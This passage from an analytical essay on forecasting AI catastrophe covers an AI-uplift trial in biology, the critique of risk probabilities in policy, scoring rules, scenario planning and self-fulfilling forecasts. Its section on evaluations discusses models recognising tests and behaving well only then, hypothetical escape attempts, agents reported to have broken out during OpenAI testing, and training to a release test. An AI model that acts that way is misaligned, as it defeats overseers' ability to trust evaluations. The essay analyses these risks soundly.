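Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a risk model when nobody can test the whole. An analyst can choose which parts to test by changing one input at a time and seeing how much the result changes. If moving an input from 10 to 50 per cent hardly affects the result, an error in that input matters little, and research money is better spent testing other inputs.

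Some routes to misuse depend on AI letting untrained people do laboratory work that would otherwise need an expert. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 153 novices (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The tasks together represented the main steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Random assignment should roughly balance talent and motivation between the groups.

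Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of those without it (6.6 per cent). This difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse. With so few successes, the true completion rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 13 per cent. The result is strong evidence that models from mid-2025 did not let most novices do this work, but AI could still have doubled a small chance of success.

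Results on the separate tasks suggest a modest benefit from AI. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five, and the researchers estimated from the pooled results that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the results are also compatible with no benefit.

A forecaster can use the trial to lower the estimate for one condition at one date. The trial doesn't show what newer models can do, or how much AI helps a trained biologist, who may know better what to ask. It also leaves out other steps, such as choosing a pathogen, obtaining materials and releasing the result. If AI helps much more with one of those steps than with laboratory work, the whole route could become more likely even though this trial found little effect.

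Another problem with experiments on AI systems is that a system may recognise that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Their results imply that the best model, given one transcript of each kind, would identify the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people.

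Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model would try to escape from its operators if it thought it could get away with it. A test catches such a model 90 per cent of the time, provided the model doesn't recognise the test. If it never does, a clean result lowers the 20 per cent to

(0.20 × 0.10) ÷ (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80) = 2.4 per cent

Suppose a dangerous model recognises the test 80 per cent of the time and always behaves well when it does. If it also passes 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't recognise the test, its overall chance of passing is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.10, or 82 per cent. A clean result then lowers the probability that the model is dangerous only from 20 per cent to 17. Running the same test ten more times may not help. If the model recognises the test by some feature of its design, it will probably do so every time.

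Bad behaviour in a test remains strong evidence, since a model that knows someone is watching has more reason to behave well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that OpenAI was testing them and broke out anyway. Good behaviour is weaker evidence for the same reason, and this weakens one of the best indicators from the adversarial collaboration. A failure to find dangerous abilities by 2030 should reassure the concerned participants less if AI systems have become good at recognising evaluations.

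### The case against using these probabilities in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no forecaster has good grounds for any particular probability of AI catastrophe. They accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events and don't object to such forecasts as research, but they oppose governments using them to justify burdensome restrictions, such as limits on releasing AI models that anyone can download. They argue that a government owes people reasons for limiting their freedom, and that a number based on a forecaster's intuition doesn't qualify.

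Narayanan and Kapoor compare forecasts of AI risk with estimates of the risk from asteroid impacts. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that relates an asteroid's size to its frequency and effects, so they can estimate the risk from impacts larger than any that people have observed. Narayanan and Kapoor find neither a suitable reference class nor a reliable theory for AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at less than a hundredth of that.

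Surveys can make the spread even harder to interpret. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85 per cent if the 18 were independent, but could be as low as 10 per cent if they always occurred together. The tournament's AI experts gave a 0.35 per cent chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030. Either the two panels had very different catastrophes in mind, or they disagree far more than experts on the same subject should.

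Good scores on ordinary questions don't show that a forecaster can judge very small risks, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, because scoring rules barely penalize overstating them. If the true chance of an event is 0.01 per cent and a forecaster says 1 per cent, the estimate is a hundred times too high but adds only about 0.0001 to the expected Brier score. Saying 60 per cent about a fair coin adds 0.01, a hundred times as much. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. Telling the two apart by their total scores would take about a trillion forecasts with the Brier score, or a hundred million with the logarithmic score, another common scoring rule.

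This example overstates the difficulty. An evaluator could collect all the cases in which the cautious forecaster said 1 per cent and count how many came true, instead of comparing total scores. In the example, only about half of 1 per cent would. Around 1,600 such cases would be enough for the evaluator to notice the discrepancy, and the forecaster would produce them in about 160,000 forecasts. Forecasters could reach 1,600 cases sooner by concentrating on rare events. The more serious obstacle is that skill at estimating the chance of floods or coups may not carry over to AI.

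Narayanan and Kapoor also think the published estimates are probably too high. People who believe that AI could transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says zero about something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to give a higher estimate. But some errors can make estimates too low. The superforecasters, who gave low estimates of catastrophe, greatly underestimated AI's progress, on which those estimates partly depended. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons to expect underestimates but find them less persuasive, and they set them aside because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want restrictions.

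A reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claims that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why governments shouldn't also choose policies that would help if it is high.

How much the probability matters depends on the cost of the policy. Suppose an AI catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, and a measure would reduce its probability by a tenth. The measure is worth its cost if

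cost < probability × 0.1 × $10 trillion

| Cost of the measure | Lowest probability that justifies it | Superforecasters (2.13%) | AI experts (12%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.1% | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| $50 billion | 5% | Not worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| $200 billion | 20% | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile |

A government can approve the cheapest measure and reject the most expensive one without deciding which group to believe. It needs a better estimate only for the measures in between. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest for expensive restrictions and weakest for cheap precautions, such as requiring companies to report serious incidents. Their critics could answer that $10 trillion is far too low a cost to assign to a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and a higher figure would justify more expensive measures at the same probability.

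In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise officials to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of basing a plan on a single estimate. Language models drafted most of the report, which RAND published, and researchers then checked and revised it. It covers when AGI will arrive, not whether it will cause a catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues share many of Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about accuracy, and note that AGI has never arrived before, so no one can score forecasters on past cases. They think governments should prepare for the early arrival of AGI as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is.

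They also want officials to agree in advance on what would make them reconsider. Two of their examples are an AI system that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI systems that substantially automate more than half of AI research. If either happened, plans that assume AGI is decades away would need revision.

This approach reduces the need for exact probabilities but doesn't remove it. RAND's planners look for plausible, consequential scenarios that governments are unprepared for, and calling a scenario plausible is already a rough judgement of its probability. No government can prepare for everything, so officials choosing between two plausible scenarios still need some idea of which is more likely.

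### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a forecast of rain, a forecast about AI can affect the outcome by changing what companies and governments do. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about how quickly computer chips were improving. The industry adopted it as a schedule because companies expected to lose to their rivals if they fell behind. Gordon Moore, who made the observation, later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

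Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon could help bring it about by attracting money and talent, or by persuading a government that it has to beat a rival. A forecast of catastrophe may instead prevent what it predicts. Suppose a forecaster correctly says there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, a government responds with new safeguards, and the chance falls to 2 per cent. If no catastrophe occurs, critics may still cite the forecast as another failed prediction of doom.

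Forecasters can reduce this confusion by giving separate estimates for different policies. In the example, they could say 10 per cent without the safeguards and 2 per cent with them. If they also think the government has an even chance of adopting the safeguards, their overall forecast is 6 per cent. The two figures are more useful to officials, because the difference between them is the estimated effect of the safeguards. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because most forecasts don't show how a decision would affect the outcome. But only one of the two policies will happen, so nobody can check the estimate for the other.

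Even "without safeguards" can be hard to define. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that astronomers can estimate asteroid risk by ignoring human activity, since asteroids would come anyway. But AI would not exist without human activity, and companies work to make their systems controllable as an ordinary part of building a useful product. A forecaster therefore has to specify the starting point, such as today's laws and safety spending.

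Indicators can lose their value in a similar way. If a model must pass a particular test before release, the company has a reason to train it for that test. The score may then improve without the model becoming any safer. Evaluators can make this harder by keeping some tests secret and replacing them often, but results are then harder to compare from year to year.

### Choosing between methods

The main methods of forecasting AI catastrophe need different inputs and tend to go wrong in different ways. Agreement between estimates from two different methods is therefore better evidence than agreement between two estimates from the same method, unless one forecaster's judgement supplied the numbers for both.

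| Method | Inputs | Typical error | Known record on rare events | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged estimates | A list of conditions, with a conditional probability for each | Treating linked conditions as independent, or leaving out other routes | The 1975 reactor study identified important kinds of accident but understated the uncertainty of its rates. Nobody can yet score an estimate for AI catastrophe. | Finding where people disagree and which condition to study next |
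| Case histories | Documents, logs and testimony about a particular event | Hindsight, and studying failures without comparable successes | Good explanations of some past disasters, but no scored record of predicting new ones | Finding conditions, pressures and weak safeguards |
| Base rates | Counts of similar past cases | Choosing a class that doesn't fit | Useful for disasters that recur. A record with no events gives only an upper limit. | A starting estimate, and a check on extreme claims |
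| Scenarios | Important variables, causal reasoning and imagination | Mistaking vivid detail for probability | *AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred, and its accuracy so far is no test of its catastrophic ending. | Finding overlooked routes and testing plans |
| Expert aggregation | Independent estimates from many people, often followed by discussion | Errors that the whole group shares | Medians beat typical individuals on short-range questions. For extinction by AI, the medians of two skilled groups differ eightfold, and nobody can score either. | Forecasting milestones and combining scattered knowledge |
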